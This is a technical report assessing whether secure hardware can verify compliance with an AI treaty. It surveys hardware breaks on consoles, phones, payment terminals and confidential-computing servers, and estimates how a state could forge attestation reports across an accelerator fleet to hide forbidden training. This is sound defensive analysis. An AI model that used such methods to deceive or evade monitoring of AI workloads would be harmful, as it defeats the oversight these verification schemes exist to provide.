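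Roche reported the vulnerability to Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German certification bodies on 19 April 2024. Infineon asked for more technical details, and neither confirmed nor denied his suspicion that all its security chips running the library were vulnerable. On 26 July, it told him that it had a working patch, which used a much longer random number to disguise *k*. Infineon offered him a patched chip to test, but he declined because he could not check the fix properly without the source code. He left that check to the evaluation laboratories.

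When Roche published his report, he knew of no certificate for the patched library, and he noted that most chips already in use cannot receive the update. Yubico had been replacing Infineon's library with its own and released new YubiKey firmware in May 2024, but owners cannot install it on older keys. The flaw also affected Yubico's HSM, the YubiHSM 2, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024).

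Before EUCLEAK, independent researchers had already found flaws in chips that had passed high-level evaluations. Roche considers the ROCA and TPM-Fail attacks the most important recent cases. In 2021 he and a colleague extracted keys from an older NXP chip used in Google's Titan security key, after about ten hours with the device. EUCLEAK was cheaper to carry out and affected a far wider range of products.

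An accelerator that signs attestation reports could be open to a similar attack if its signing program leaked in the same way. The Prover could request as many signatures as it liked and take its time recording them. Every chip would run the same program, so a leak found in one would expose the whole model range, although the Prover would still have to record each accelerator separately.

### The case for certification

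EUCLEAK shows that AVA_VAN.5 certification does not rule out a cheap attack, but it does not show that certification is useless. Roche first looked for a weakness in the main calculation behind each signature and found none. He turned to the inversion only because he was surprised that its duration varied. One overlooked step gives an attacker much less to work with than an unprotected chip does, and exploiting it still took a specialist two years of intermittent work. Roche strongly advises people to keep using the affected products instead of switching to ones without a security chip.

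Certification also requires skilled people to attack a product before customers rely on it. A presentation at CARDIS (2012), a smart card research conference, describes how certification bodies check that laboratories are competent and keep their knowledge up to date. The laboratories share catalogues of attack methods, so one laboratory's discovery can become part of another's tests. Eurosmart (2022) explains that developers renew certificates several times during a product's life and that a newly discovered flaw can trigger a reassessment.

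The later history of the ATECC chips shows how repeated attacks can improve a product, though certification did not cause the first improvements. After his earlier report, Hériveaux turned to the successor chip, the ATECC608A, whose software checks access twice. *Defeating a secure element with multiple laser fault injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes how he defeated both checks with two laser pulses, eventually succeeding in 93.7% of attempts. He acknowledges that his experience with the first chip helped.

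Microchip added more countermeasures in the ATECC608B, but *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) presented three new vulnerabilities. Microchip had changed only the built-in software, so the chip still had the memory that Hériveaux considered the circuit's main weakness. Microchip's *Vulnerability Analysis* reports that a SOG-IS laboratory has since given a later version, the ATECC608C, the top rating for resistance to attack. If the laboratory scored it correctly, the easiest attack it found was at least 11 points harder than the one on the first chip. That difficulty would stop many criminals, but not necessarily a state.

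### A rating above "high"

Raising the threshold from 31 to, say, 50 would not by itself give a treaty the assurance it needs, because the total does not show how much of the work an attacker must repeat on each device.

The state laboratory's attack described above scored 33 points, 13 of them for repeating it. Another attack could also score 33, with 29 points for finding it and only 4 for repeating it. Finding it might take over four months, experts in several fields, critical design knowledge, more than a hundred chips and several kinds of bespoke instrument. A technician with standard equipment might then need less than an hour to repeat it on each chip. A product vulnerable to the second attack would get the same certificate as one vulnerable to the first, but a Prover could defeat it far more easily across a whole data centre. A treaty rating would have to report the money and instrument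 time needed to find an attack separately from those needed to repeat it.

If finding an attack reveals a master key that every chip shares, evaluators award no points for repeating it, so all 31 points have to come from the first column. A treaty could go further and refuse any design with such a key, since a state could pay for even a very expensive discovery.

The evaluators would also have to assume a different attacker: a Prover that has the design files, can make its own open samples, can ruin thousands of chips and can run many instruments at once for years. ENISA's rules leave some room for this, since they recommend deciding what is practical for each attack scenario. For a treaty, the relevant period would be how long an accelerator and its successors remain useful for forbidden work.

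The smart card table has no factor for whether an attack leaves a trace or whether the chip still works afterwards. A treaty rating would need to measure how many chips still work after an attack, and how often an inspector who knows what to look for can recognise those chips.

It would also have to include how much effort had gone into trying to break the product. A pass after 50 person-years of failed attacks is much stronger evidence than a pass after three person-months, but the rating does not distinguish them. The parties could hire rival laboratories to attack the same chip for years, pay outsiders for any flaws they find, and publish the total effort alongside the result.

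## How long consoles, phones and payment terminals held out

Owners of popular devices sometimes spend years attacking a single product, which no evaluation laboratory does. A games console has to enforce its manufacturer's rules in a customer's home, much as a monitored accelerator would have to enforce treaty rules in the Prover's data centre. A phone has to resist whoever steals or confiscates it, and a payment terminal has to resist dishonest shop staff. Manufacturers have sold millions of these devices, and anyone who breaks into one can gain free games, other people's money or a reputation.

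The table covers only public attacks. The root of trust is the part of a device that all its other security checks depend on. It usually includes a boot ROM, a short program fixed in the silicon that runs first and checks the next piece of code.

| Device | Launch | First serious break | Root of trust broken | Type of attack | Fixable in devices already sold? | Class break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
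| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 | Dec 2010 | Glitch on the memory connection, then a signing error | Partly | Yes, through the signing keys |
| Nintendo Switch | Mar 2017 | Dec 2017 | Apr 2018 | Software flaws, including one in the boot ROM | Not the boot ROM flaw | Yes |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | 2024 | 2026 | Software flaw, then two voltage glitches | Not the glitches | No, each console needs its own glitching |
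| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 | Not fully; keys reportedly leaked in Dec 2025 | Software flaws, possibly fault injection for the keys | Not the keys | Yes, through software |
| iPhones with a Secure Enclave | Sept 2013 | Dec 2013 | Sept 2019 | Software flaws, including one in the boot ROM | Not the boot ROM flaw | Yes, up to the iPhone X |
| Titan M chip in Google phones | Oct 2018 | 2022 | Boot ROM not needed | Software flaw | Yes | Yes, until the update |
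| Two payment terminals | Mid-2000s | 2008 | Not needed | Tapping an unprotected wire | No | Same weak spot in every unit, but one unit at a time |

### A console that treats its owner as the attacker

Console makers sell hardware cheaply and earn their money from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Hackers had defeated the Xbox 360's security by glitching its reset line. For its successor, the Xbox One, Microsoft developed a new main chip with AMD. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on it, explained the design in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. Because owners can attach their own electronics to any pin, Microsoft designed the console to treat all data from the disc, the hard drive and even working memory as untrusted.

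Microsoft's console design trusts the main chip. Engineers who heard Chen speak report in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) that Microsoft considered a 28 nm die too expensive for an owner to modify. Microsoft wanted any hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600.

For $600, an attacker can rent two hours on the laser microscope that Krachenfels and colleagues used to read keys from a chip. Microsoft chose not to defend against attackers who would pay for such instruments. The reasoning behind the $600 figure, that an attack should cost more than it earns, also applies to a treaty, but a Prover could gain far more from an attack. At $2 an hour, an accelerator provides about $17,500 of computing time in a year, and a state may value secret AI development well above the market price.

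The design also limited the damage from any one flaw. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the researcher Markus Gaasedelen, describes every layer of software above the boot ROM as disposable. Microsoft protected each layer separately and kept changing the keys, so exploiting one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Hackers released an exploit for one of the upper layers in 2024, but one of its developers played it down in a forum thread, crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, because it had not compromised the host operating system underneath.

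Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM itself in 2026, about 12 years after launch. The ROM has about 19 KB of program code, and a participant in the same thread who had watched the talk wrote that it contains no bugs. Gaasedelen therefore disturbed the chip's supply voltage twice as it started. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the first glitch stops the chip from turning on its memory protection, and the second diverts the processor to the attacker's code. Microsoft had expected glitching and added random delays to disrupt the timing. Each glitch works about once in 100 tries, so the pair succeeds about once in 10,000. Finding the right settings takes millions of restarts. A successful attacker controls the security processor before it has checked anything. The flaw affects early Xbox One hardware, and Microsoft cannot patch it.

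At five seconds per attempt, an automated rig would need about 14 hours on average to break into one console. If a similar attack worked on accelerators, 100 rigs could break into 10,000 of them in about two months. Accelerators may take longer to restart, though, and settings that work on one unit may need adjusting for the next.

### Three consoles that fell sooner

Chen's talk abstract also wrongly presents Sony's PlayStation 4 as uncracked after nearly six years, although owners had been running pirated games on older PS4 firmware since early 2018. The other consoles in the table were also cracked much sooner than the Xbox One.

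Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted about three years before George Hotz, an American hacker, took control of its hypervisor, the software layer that supervises the operating system. He did this by disturbing the console's memory connection with an electrical pulse. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed something worse. Sony signed its software with ECDSA, the signature method that Roche attacked in EUCLEAK, but had used the same secret number *k* every time instead of a new one. Two signatures then share the same *r*, and subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

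*s*₁ − *s*₂ = *k*⁻¹(*h*₁ − *h*₂) mod *N*

Everything here except *k* is public, so anyone could solve for *k* and then for Sony's private key. With that key, hackers could sign software that consoles accepted as Sony's own. Sony changed the keys for later software but could not change those built into consoles it had already sold.

The Nintendo Switch lasted 13 months before hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of its main chip, NVIDIA's Tegra X1. In recovery mode, the chip copied data from a USB cable without properly checking that it would fit, and the excess overwrote memory that controlled what the processor ran next. Nintendo sold corrected consoles later that year. A correct length check would have stopped the attack, so the Switch is poor evidence that physical access eventually defeats any protection, though Trent (2019) uses it that way in *The Power of Physical Access*.

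The PlayStation 5 had stronger software defences, but hackers had a working exploit within two years. In *Modders have jailbroken the PlayStation 5 on year-old firmware*, Di Benedetto (2022) describes one that opened the console's debug menu. For the next several years, hackers spent months on each new exploit while Sony patched the last one. That changed in September 2026 with Relapse, which works on nearly any firmware older than a version Sony had released about two weeks earlier. According to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026), the jailbreak takes less than a minute.

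Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suspects that AI coding assistants explain the faster pace but has no confirmation from the hackers. There is better evidence of AI's role in finding a PS5 hypervisor flaw that came to light in October. CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026) reports that a hacker known as Jordy found it with AI.

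Attackers have also come close to the PS5's boot ROM. A security researcher known as tihmstar wanted to add his own songs to a virtual-reality game, but gave up on a software attack when the console's defences blocked him. He instead bought cheap desktop motherboards that use PS5 chips with factory defects in their graphics circuits. In CCC's *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths* (2025), the description of his talk, he reports running code at the highest privilege level of the board's security processor and finding at least six flaws that no update can fix. Not all of them affect the console. *39c3*, an attendee's account of the conference, says he extracted boot ROMs, and King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5’s security mechanisms* (2026) adds that he had not yet run his own code in one.

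A few days after the talk, somebody leaked what appear to be the PS5's boot ROM keys. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys, if genuine, would let hackers decrypt and study the next stage of the boot process, and that Sony could replace them only in new chips. The keys alone do not unlock a console. A commenter in gloxkiqcza's forum thread *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (2026) attributes the extraction to fault injection, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

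tihmstar also describes new ways to glitch a board without removing its many capacitors, and despite powerful voltage regulators that smooth out disturbances. An accelerator has both. They may therefore protect it less than the experiments on small programmable chips suggested.

### Phones and the limit on guesses

A phone can encrypt its files with a key derived from both the passcode, which a thief does not know, and a secret stored inside a security processor. The thief then has to guess passcodes on the phone itself, no faster than that processor allows. Apple's security processor, the Secure Enclave, is built into the main chip, while Google's Titan M is a separate chip.

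The iPhone 5c has no Secure Enclave and kept its count of wrong guesses in an ordinary memory chip. In 2016, Sergei Skorobogatov at Cambridge copied that chip and restored the copy after every few guesses, which reset the count. He used inexpensive parts and estimated that an attacker could try every four-digit passcode in about 40 hours.

In September 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Like the Switch flaw, it was a memory error in the code that handles USB. Apple could not patch it in phones already sold, though its chips from 2018 onwards do not have the flaw. Anyone with a cable could run their own code on an affected phone's main processor until the phone restarted. But in models with a Secure Enclave, the Enclave still limited passcode guesses. In 2020 Pangu, a Chinese hacking team, announced an unpatchable flaw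 in the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM on some older models.

Titan M also failed because of a software error. In 2022, researchers at the French company Quarkslab found a flaw that let them write a single byte out of bounds. They used it to run arbitrary code on the chip and read secrets it protects. Google fixed the flaw with an update and paid them $75,000.

Police forces buy unlocking tools from companies such as Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, the maker of GrayKey. A phone is much easier to search if it has been unlocked since it last started, because some of its keys are still in memory. The companies keep their tools' capabilities confidential, but some documents have leaked. In April 2024 Cellebrite listed locked iPhones running iOS 17.4, then the latest version, as "in research". That autumn, GrayKey could get partial data from the newest iPhones running the first release of iOS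 18. According to a Cellebrite briefing leaked in October 2025, the company could extract some data from Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones, even straight after a restart, but could not brute-force their passcodes.

Forensic tools can usually unlock a phone eventually. A phone in an evidence locker receives no security updates, so the police can keep it until somebody finds a flaw in its software. Apple responded in late 2024 by making iPhones restart after about three days without being unlocked, which clears the keys from memory. A Prover could likewise keep an accelerator in a laboratory and wait for an attack that works on it. The accelerator would need some way to make its keys useless after a period without contact.

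Separate security processors have protected phones fairly well because they only have to guard a secret and count guesses, which they can do even when an attacker controls the main processor. A guarantee processor has a harder task because it needs accurate information about what the main processor is doing, and an attacker who controls the main processor may be able to falsify that information.

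### Payment terminals

Unlike most consoles and phones, payment terminals have a tamper-responding enclosure. In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson described defeating two certified terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had switches or meshes that would erase the terminal's keys if someone opened it. Without opening either one, the Cambridge researchers reached the wire that carries data between the customer's card and the terminal, using a bent paperclip through an existing gap in the Ingenico and a needle through a small drilled hole in the Dione.

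That wire carried the card details and, with most British cards of the time, the unencrypted PIN. A small recorder attached to it would have collected enough data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted one. In CCC's *Security Failures in Smart Card Payment Systems*, Murdoch lists the requirements as a paperclip, basic technical skills and off-the-shelf electronics.

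The individual protections mostly worked as designed. The terminal's own keys stayed safe, but the enclosure did not cover the data that criminals wanted. Drimer and colleagues returned to the case in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) and blamed the certification process as well as the design. They pointed out that manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, so the laboratories have little reason to be strict.

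Drimer and Murdoch had earlier replaced the insides of a genuine terminal and made it play Tetris. Shostack quotes their explanation in *Chip, Pin and Tetris* that even perfect tamper resistance only stops an opened terminal from communicating with the bank. A customer who sees a familiar case will still type in a PIN. Similarly, an inspector who recognises an accelerator by its housing could fail to notice that its insides had been replaced.

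Criminals used more elaborate versions of these attacks. In October 2008 Joel Brenner, then head of US counterintelligence, described terminals that someone had altered in or near a factory in China and resealed without visible damage. They had reached supermarkets in several European countries and were sending card details abroad. Investigators could identify them by weight, because the hidden parts added about 100 grams. A seal applied by the buyer would not reveal this tampering, because it happened before delivery.

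Newer terminals separate their functions better. Stefan Gloor, a Swiss security researcher, examined a Worldline Yomani XR in 2025. The terminal detected that he had opened it and stopped working normally. But he found that a debugging port behind an outside hatch gave full control of its Linux system without a password. A separate processor handled cards and PINs, and he found no evidence that the open port exposed them, so the mistake did much less harm than the exposed wire had in 2008.

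### How the attackers got in

None of the breaks in the table required a focused ion beam (FIB). Most exploited ordinary software errors, several of them in boot ROMs, where the manufacturer could not fix them. The first break of the PlayStation 3 and the last break of the Xbox One used glitching. The payment terminals failed because their designers protected the wrong parts.

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) complain that researchers often cite console modification chips to motivate new tamper detectors but rarely discuss implementation errors or whole-system design. The record supports their complaint, since a better mesh would not have helped against Sony's repeated *k* or the USB flaw in the Switch.

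A lack of invasive attacks would not prove that the silicon itself is safe, since attackers rarely need expensive methods when cheap ones work. Microsoft blocked most of the cheap methods on the Xbox One, and Gaasedelen moved on to glitching. Invasive work may also have contributed to his attack. The forum participant who summarised his talk wrote that somebody had obtained the boot ROM's code by imaging the chip with an electron microscope.

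According to 3mdeb's notes, a group bought several Xbox consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer, and worked out where to drill into it to destroy the part that enforced its security. The notes do not name the model, but it was probably the Xbox 360, whose owners learned to disable a protection in the disc drive by drilling into one of its chips. Once laboratory work had identified the right spot, others could repeat the attack with a drill and a steady hand.

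Careful engineering still delayed attackers for years. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes a long search for flaws in that console's hypervisor, where the public had previously found only one software bug. The newer Xbox One remained secure for as long as it was on sale. An accelerator that held out for 12 years would probably stay secure until it was no longer useful for frontier AI, if its attackers were no stronger than those the Xbox One faced.

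### Motive, secrecy and money

The Xbox One also gave people fewer reasons to attack it. Microsoft let owners install their own software through an official developer mode, so hobbyists could run emulators or experiment without breaking the console's security. Many of its games were available on PCs too.

The PlayStation 3 offers a rough comparison between periods with and without official Linux support. Sony originally allowed owners to install Linux, but withdrew the option in April 2010, soon after Hotz's attack. Attackers recovered the console's signing keys within nine months. The fail0verflow group argued that the console had lasted as long as it did because skilled hobbyists had been content with Linux. The timing fits this explanation, but Hotz's work had also drawn attention to the console, so the two causes are hard to separate.

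The Xbox One went twelve years without a public break, but nobody knows how many people tried to break it or for how long. Its record therefore doesn't show that it withstood twelve years of serious effort. Devices that few people attack look stronger than they are, and this is even more true of the HSMs discussed earlier. An accelerator that held a state back from the AI frontier would attract far more effort than a console that most hackers ignored.

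Secrecy also makes the record look better. Jordy, the hacker who found the PS5 hypervisor flaw, had earlier reported two other flaws through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. HackerOne told him that someone else had already reported them and that he would not be paid. According to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026), he then announced that an exploit would be released. Sony paid him $50,000 for the hypervisor flaw, and console modders complained that the deal had ruined their plans. Whether the public learned how to use each flaw depended partly on who paid. At least one other person had also found the first two flaws without publishing them.

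Governments pay more for attacks and keep them secret for longer. The FBI got into an iPhone 5c belonging to one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, reportedly for about $900,000. The public did not learn who had done the work until *The Washington Post* named Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, five years later. The table therefore gives the latest date by which someone could break into each device, and a well-funded attacker may have succeeded years earlier.

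Most of the people behind the public attacks had small budgets and worked under legal threat. Hawking notes that US law forbids people to bypass the protections on their own consoles, although it makes exceptions for phones and routers. A state's engineers would have salaries and legal protection. But thousands of hobbyists can build on a published finding, while a secret laboratory has to rely on its own staff.

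The comparison is also unfair to the defenders because a console maker has to save money on every part, and its product must run complicated games and a web browser. The makers of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars could afford a better enclosure, and a guarantee processor could run much less software. These differences should remove many of the errors in the table, but the Xbox One's boot ROM was already small, carefully written and hardened against glitches, and a researcher without a state's resources still broke it.

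## Physical attacks on confidential computing in AI servers

Confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a server without having to trust the company that runs it, is the closest existing product to a chip that attests to its own workload. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that defeat it using equipment costing about $1,000 or less. Unlike most laboratory attacks on chips, these leave the chip intact and working.

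### What confidential computing protects

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, software computers that share its hardware. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt each virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor that manages the server can read only scrambled data. Intel's older SGX protects a single program in a similar way. The processor also signs an attestation report on what it has loaded, and the customer can check this report before sending any data.

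NVIDIA's version extends this protection to the accelerator, but it relies on a confidential virtual machine on the host processor. According to Gu and colleagues, this virtual machine holds the customer's code and data first and has full authority to configure the accelerator. An attacker who takes it over therefore also undermines the accelerator's protection.

The accelerator's report covers its own firmware and configuration, while the host processor's covers the virtual machine that sends work to the accelerator. A Verifier who wants to know which program is running therefore relies mainly on the host processor.

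Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on the memory connections from their threat models, much as NVIDIA excludes opening the package. They expect the data centre to keep attackers away. In the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing creates), an employee of the blockchain company Ritual defends this as reasonable for most customers. The employee points out that Google surrounds its servers with armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. Under an AI agreement, however, the guards would work for the Prover and would let its technicians in.

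### Four attacks on the memory connection

In all four attacks, the attacker controls the server's software and places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers extracted or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | An attestation key, then forged SGX reports |
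| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Decrypted SGX data; an AMD report that vouched for a backdoored virtual machine |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, then forged SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Private data from a TDX virtual machine; a forged TDX report |

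The attacks exploit two weaknesses that Intel and AMD accepted so that they could encrypt a large server's entire memory. The same data written to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack on Intel SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer is passive and that the team built it from second-hand electronics. Extracting a key took less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual essay. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret that its nodes share.

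Battering RAM, an attack by a separate group, interferes with memory instead of only observing it. It costs less than $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). The group recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine and substituted it for that of a malicious one during startup. AMD's security processor then "attested the backdoored VM as genuine" (Keysight, 2025).

Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. A month later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. They built their setup for under $1,000 with hobbyists' tools, and note that earlier work had priced such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with every security update and the highest trust rating. The Ritual essay gives an attack time of about 15 minutes, but press coverage that Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against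 Secure Enclaves* gives three.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on using old data that the attacker chose. The attack runs at full memory speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which a careful observer might notice. An attacker needs a few minutes with the server to install the board and can do everything else through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

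TDX has a stronger optional mode that stops DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. It does not stop attackers from forging the fingerprint of a virtual machine they launched themselves. The mode would help a cloud customer but not a Verifier, because the Prover launches its own virtual machines.

The vendors have not promised to mitigate any of these attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD also calls Battering RAM out of scope in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and plans no mitigations for either. The DDRop researchers informed both companies before publishing.

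A vendor may still act on an attack it considers "out of scope." AMD released updates in December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access, covered in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though its threat model excludes the attack. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold.

New hardware could better resist this kind of attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that the SGX in Intel's older consumer chips resisted it because the encryption varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this kind of encryption when it raised the memory SGX could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. They write that protecting that much memory without the weakness is still a research problem. A treaty chip, however, might need the stronger encryption only for the small part of memory that its monitor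 uses.

### Why a forged report is worse than a leak

Most customers buy confidential computing to protect secrets, so they worry about leaks. A Verifier has little reason to care whether the Prover can read the memory of its own servers, since they hold the Prover's own models and data. But the Verifier can only see the workload through the attestation report. If the Prover can forge that report, the Verifier cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

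TEE.fail showed how this affects NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to claim that they were running a trusted virtual machine, then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an accelerator or forge its signature. Applications accepted the combination, while the work ran without protection. This is a cheap version of the swap in which a genuine accelerator signs reports for work done elsewhere.

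A Prover might not need the second computer. It could leave the declared accelerator in place, running its approved firmware and signing accurate reports about itself, and forge only the host processor's report on the program. The accelerator's own defences, including those that protect its fused key, would not prevent this.

The attack could also be repeated across a whole fleet. A Verifier who keeps a register of processors would notice if one stolen identity signed for ten thousand machines, so the Prover would have to extract a key from every server. With eight accelerators to a server, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 servers. At 15 minutes per server, ten technicians could finish in about eight working weeks with perhaps $10,000 of equipment. This estimate excludes the time to take servers out of service and return them, and assumes the attack works as quickly on every machine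 as in the demonstration. Even if it took ten times as long, it would be far cheaper than reading antifuses, and the Prover would lose no accelerators.

An inspector would have a better chance of catching DDRop than TEE.fail. A key stolen with TEE.fail keeps working after the attacker removes the interposer, so a later search of the server may find nothing. DDRop's boards have to be in place whenever the Prover starts a virtual machine it wants to disguise. Equipping 12,500 servers would cost about $2 million in parts. An inspector who arrived unannounced and opened a few servers could find the boards. To avoid this, the Prover would need enough warning to remove them.

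Current remedies rely on knowing where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Ordinary attestation cannot establish a machine's location. The Ritual essay explains that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Intel has therefore proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which whoever controls a server signs a statement tied to that server's processor.

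Such an endorsement is worthless to a Verifier if the Prover signs it. It could be more useful if inspectors from both sides signed it after checking and sealing the server. A factory reset at that point would give the processor a new identity, making any keys stolen earlier useless. The seal or enclosure would then have to stop anyone from reaching the memory slots again.

### The SGX wrapping key and attacks by software

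On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a Global Wrapping Key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor, a low-cost chip for personal computers. The chip uses this key to decrypt its individual SGX key. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current security updates and had been improperly configured by their manufacturer. He exploited flaws that Intel had addressed as far back as 2017. The attack affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, and it does not affect TDX.

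Intel's reply is reassuring for people who keep their machines up to date, but less so for a Verifier, because a Prover can deliberately keep a machine unpatched. If all chips in the family share the wrapping key, as its name suggests, an attacker could use one unpatched machine to weaken the protection of every updated one. The attacker would still have to obtain each chip's encrypted individual key, so this is only part of a class break. Intel said it would update its attestation service for the affected chips, which would let customers treat them with more suspicion.

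Some attackers can forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that misdirects the security processor's memory traffic while the server starts, leaving important protections switched off. The attacker can then produce valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root seed for attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, also using only software. Even a perfect enclosure around the server would not have stopped either attack.

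A state might also be able to use legal powers instead of a physical attack. The Ritual essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that the US government could order them to hand these over in secret. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But if the United States were the Prover, a rival would have to consider that it was relying on signatures from companies subject to US law.

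### What Vera Rubin's encryption changes

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, including NVLink, the network that joins the accelerators. Someone who taps a cable inside the rack should therefore see only encrypted data.

The more important change for a Verifier may be that NVIDIA makes both the host processor and the accelerator. A stolen Intel key is no use in a rack without Intel processors, and NVIDIA could bind the two chips' reports together so that nobody could substitute a report from another computer. VentureBeat does not say whether NVIDIA has done this. Nobody has published an interposer attack on the new rack, but the rack is too recent for that to be much evidence that it can resist one.

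Encrypting every connection is not enough by itself, since TEE.fail and DDRop both defeated encrypted memory. A Verifier would need to know whether Rubin's encryption changes with every write and whether the processor can detect old data. Rack-scale encryption does not stop the invasive and laser attacks described earlier, because code and data are still unencrypted inside the accelerator. It also does not address accelerators outside the rack that the Prover never declared. The Hopper and Blackwell accelerators already in Intel and AMD servers will keep the old weakness for as long as those servers run.

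### When the signature itself is weak

Even a chip with perfect physical protection relies on a signature scheme that is secure only if nobody can derive the private key from the public key. An attacker who could do so could forge the chip's reports without going near it. If the manufacturer's root key had the same weakness, the result would be a class break.

Cryptographers sometimes find such weaknesses suddenly. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for exchanging secret keys that was then a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, one designed to withstand quantum computers. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core to break the weakest version. SIKE was not a signature method, but its flaw went unpublished for about eleven years after the mathematics behind it became public in 2011.

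Quantum computers are a more predictable threat. A large enough one could break ECDSA and most other signature methods now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in March 2025 to finish moving to post-quantum methods by 2035. An accelerator is harder to switch over than a website, because its manufacturer may have fixed the identity key in fuses and the first signature check in the boot ROM, and neither can change after the chip leaves the factory. New firmware could create a post-quantum key, but the chip would have to use its old key to prove that the new one belongs to it. The parties would therefore need to register new keys either while they still trusted the old ones or in front of inspectors.

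In its *Platform Security Report*, Intel (2026) describes itself as the first processor maker to implement "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography". Intel makes this claim about its platforms in general, and a Verifier would have to check every link in the attestation chain, from the boot ROM to the root certificate.

A state that found a weakness in a signature scheme first could also keep it secret while the other party to an agreement still relied on the scheme. A treaty chip could reduce this danger by signing each report twice, with unrelated algorithms and separate keys, so that a forger would have to break both.

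## Tests of nuclear seals and the practice of safeguards inspectors

An inspector who returns to a server after six months needs to know whether anyone has reached its memory slots in the meantime. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with casks of spent fuel and have used seals to deal with it since the 1960s.

A lock makes entry difficult, while a seal only shows that someone has entered. Anyone with cutters can get past a wire seal, but the next inspector will find it broken or missing. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) therefore defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. Roger Johnston, who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people, whereas defeating a lock or safe is about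 beating hardware.

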